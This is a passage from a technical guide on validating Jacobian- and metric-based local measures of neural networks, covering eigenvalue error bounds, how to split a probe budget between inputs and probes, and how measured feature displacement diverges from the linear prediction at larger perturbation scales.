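Knowing γ, the gap between λ and the nearest other eigenvalue, gives tighter bounds. According to the guide's Netlib page on error bounds, the eigenvalue error is then at most ρ²/γ, and the sine of the angle between v and the true eigenvector is at most ρ/γ. After one step of power iteration from (1, 0) in the worked example, λ is 17.80 and ρ is 1.76. The other eigenvalue is 2, so γ is 15.80. The eigenvalue bound is 0.195, which matches the actual error, and the angle bound is 6.4 degrees, compared with an actual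 angle of 6.3 degrees.

When the top two eigenvalues are close, the estimated direction can be far off even if the residual is tiny. If they are 1 and 0.99, an equal mixture of their eigenvectors has a residual of only 0.005 but is 45 degrees from both. A small residual also doesn't show that λ is the largest eigenvalue. In the worked example, the residual is zero when power iteration is stuck at (1, −1), which is not the top eigenvector.

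Computing the residuals for the randomized decomposition takes no additional passes, because the program has already multiplied G by every column of Q and each direction it keeps is a combination of those columns.

### Comparing with an exact matrix

An approximation can pass the first four checks and still discard something important, such as the small eigenvalues that matter for an inverse. Running the same code on a model small enough for an exact calculation and comparing the final answers can reveal such a loss. For example, Wang and colleagues could run their randomized method on GPT-2 Small, where they have the exact metric. Comparing the steering directions from the randomized and exact calculations would separate the effect of the approximation from the effect of the model.

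They do prove how accurate the metric must be. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of G after the regularizing constant is added, and let e be the largest stretch of the error in G. If q is exact, the error in the solved step is at most

e / (m(m − e)) × length of q

The exact step can be at most 1/m times as long as q. If the error e is a tenth of m, the resulting error in the step is therefore at most 11 percent of that maximum, but if e is half of m, the guarantee is worthless. Comparing the top few eigenvalues wouldn't show whether e is small enough, because an error of 1 percent in a large eigenvalue can be much larger than m.

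### Spending a fixed budget

The last check raises the question of how many probes and inputs to use. Suppose that the aim is the average of some measure, such as the trace of G, over a large set of inputs. Let b be the variance of the true value between inputs and w the variance of one probe's estimate at a given input. With N inputs and k probes at each,

variance of the average = (b + w/k) / N

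Preparing an input costs c0 and each probe costs c1, so a budget C pays for N = C/(c0 + c1 k) inputs. Substituting this gives

variance of the average = (b + w/k)(c0 + c1 k) / C

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on k, b c1 k and w c0/k. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

k = √(c0 w / (c1 b))

The budget itself drops out. A larger one should buy more inputs, with the same number of probes at each.

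For an example, take a language model whose trace varies between prompts with a standard deviation of half its mean. In units of the squared mean, b is 0.25. Assume the worst case for probing, in which one direction dominates G and w is 2. Preparing a prompt takes one forward pass and each probe takes one backward pass, so c0 and c1 are both 1. The formula gives k = 2.8. With 1,000 passes:

| Probes per prompt | Prompts | Typical error of the average |
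|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 250 | 6.1% |
| 9 | 100 | 6.9% |
| 99 | 10 | 16% |
| 199 | 5 | 23% |

With 199 probes, the trace at each prompt is accurate to about 10 percent, but the five prompts are a poor sample of all prompts. Adding a new prompt reduces both the probe error and the error from sampling so few prompts, while adding a probe at an old prompt reduces only the probe error. If the effective rank is 8 instead of 1, w falls to 0.25 and a single probe per prompt is best.

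More probes per input are worthwhile when preparing each input takes a lot of computation. If c0 were 100 passes, because the model first had to write a long answer, the best k would be 28. To estimate b and w beforehand, one can run two probes on each of about 50 inputs. Half the mean squared difference between the paired results estimates w, and the variance of the inputs' averages minus w/2 estimates b. Using the same inputs for both networks helps when comparing them, because much of the variation between inputs then cancels.

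None of this applies to a claim about one particular input, for which b is irrelevant and only more probes help.

### A correct derivative can mislead

If all six checks pass, the derivative is accurate at the input, but it may still be a poor guide to what happens a useful distance away. Hückelheim and colleagues give the example of averaging cos(ωt) over a long time T. The average is sin(ωT)/(ωT), which is close to zero unless ω is near zero. At ω = 1 and T = 1,000, its derivative with respect to ω is 0.56. At that rate, raising ω by 0.1 would raise the average by 0.056, but the average actually falls by 0.0004. The derivative is exact, but the average oscillates as ω changes, with a period much shorter than the 0.1 step.

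A finite difference with a step of 0.1 gives −0.004, which is a poor estimate of the derivative but predicts the effect of a change of that size much better than the derivative does. So a step that is too large for the third check may be right for measuring how the network responds to realistic changes.

### Measured and predicted movement at 17 scales

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured how far the local description holds for image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. For a perturbation of length η, they compute

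ratio = average of |f(x + ηu) − f(x)|² / (η² × average of |Ju|²)

where u is a random direction of length 1. The denominator is η² times the trace of G, divided by the number of inputs. A ratio of 1 means that the features move as far as the Jacobian predicts on average. Because the lengths are squared, a ratio of 4 means that they move about twice as far.

For ImageNet models they used 17 values of η, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 100. In a 224 by 224 image with colour values between 0 and 1, perturbations of these sizes typically change each colour value by 0.00003 to 0.26. At each scale they averaged over 2,048 directions per image, which takes 34,816 forward passes per image for all 17 scales. The prediction uses the same average at every scale, so it needs only 256 JVPs per image, which add about 1.5 percent to the work.

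The directions come in opposite pairs, u and −u. This cancels the third-order term in the squared displacement, which would otherwise leave a random error proportional to η. With the pairs, the ratio differs from 1 by an amount proportional to η², and in the worked example it is 1 + 0.075η². At the smallest scales, rounding error can obscure the displacement, so measurements with estimated noise above 5 percent were discarded.

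Every trained encoder had a profile of the same shape, called the bump. The ratio starts near 1, rises to a peak at an intermediate scale and then falls. The bump appeared in convolutional networks and transformers, and on five sets of 64 images that included blurred and generated pictures.

A single sigmoid unit, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has a similar profile if it starts at z = −4, where it is nearly flat:

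| Step in z | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.01 | 1.6 | 23 | 33 | 15 | 0.15 |

The ratio rises when the step reaches the steep part of the curve. It falls once the output has levelled off, because the prediction keeps growing. The bump may therefore arise because the images lie in fairly flat regions, with steeper ones some distance away, but Szymkowiak and colleagues don't claim to have established its cause.

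Randomly initialized encoders had no peak comparable to that of the trained ones. In two of the three, the ratio rose up to the largest scale, and in the third it stayed near 1 and then fell. In three classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the peak was absent at the start, appeared early in training and then largely persisted, on both training and test images. A ResNet-18 trained on randomly shuffled labels reached 89.5 percent accuracy on its training set and 10.6 percent, about chance, on the test set. It had no comparable peak, and neither did one trained on random noise. Memorizing is therefore not enough to produce the peak. However, these two networks were also trained without the random crops and flips used for the normal ones, so the labels and images were not the only difference.

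Adversarial training moved the peak to perturbations 10 to 30 times larger, mainly because the local prediction fell about 2,000-fold, which means about 45 times less stretching. The peak also grew higher with larger training perturbations. The Jacobian alone shows the 45-fold drop, but not that larger perturbations move the features much further than it predicts.

The ratio covers only random noise, which resembles neither an attack nor an ordinary change to a photograph, and at large scales the noise pushes many colour values outside the valid range. The ratio also compares only lengths, so it doesn't show whether the features moved in the predicted direction. For the 256 directions with a JVP, the cosine between the predicted and actual movement would show this without further passes.

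Checking a local measure for a particular use takes only a few of the 17 scales, chosen near the step sizes involved in that use and tested along the same directions as those steps. If the ratio there is far from 1, the measured displacement is more useful to report than the local measure.

### When a direction outlasts its magnitude

A local measure usually gives both a direction and a size, and the direction can remain useful after the size has become wrong. Suppose a network's output is the sigmoid of 3x_1 + x_2 − 4. At the origin, the output increases fastest in the direction (3, 1). The local estimate for a step of length 1.26 in that direction is a rise of 0.07, but the actual rise is 0.48, almost seven times as large. Still, no other step of that length would raise the output more, because the output depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum. Bending therefore changes the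 size of the response without changing the best direction.

Wang and colleagues report something similar for FishBack's steering direction. They derive a length within which their second-order estimate of the KL divergence is reliable. If the third-order error is at most K times the cube of the step's length, and the smallest eigenvalue of G in the space they search is m, then the error is at most a fraction s of the estimate for steps no longer than

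s m / (2K)

They then tested longer steps on a synthetic softmax model small enough that they could calculate the best direction exactly. In three versions of the model, with 300 cases each, the median step was 82, 288 and 1,183 times longer than this limit. The median cosine between FishBack's direction and the best one was still at least 0.997. Steps that ignored the metric caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as much divergence.

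The large factors partly reflect how cautious the limit is. It assumes that the step lies along the least sensitive direction and that the third-order error is as large as it can be. Along a direction whose eigenvalue is 1,000 times m, the same argument allows a step 1,000 times longer. Exceeding the limit therefore doesn't show that the KL estimate failed. The result comes from the synthetic model, and a trained transformer may bend in ways this model doesn't.

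The Jacobian can rank directions wrongly when the network bends differently along them. In the worked example at (2, 1), it predicts that a step of length 2 moves the outputs by 8.5 along (−1, −1) but only 2.8 along (1, −1). The actual distances are 4.5 and 6.8, so the direction predicted to have the smaller effect has the larger one. Checking this takes one forward pass at the original input and one at the end of each step.
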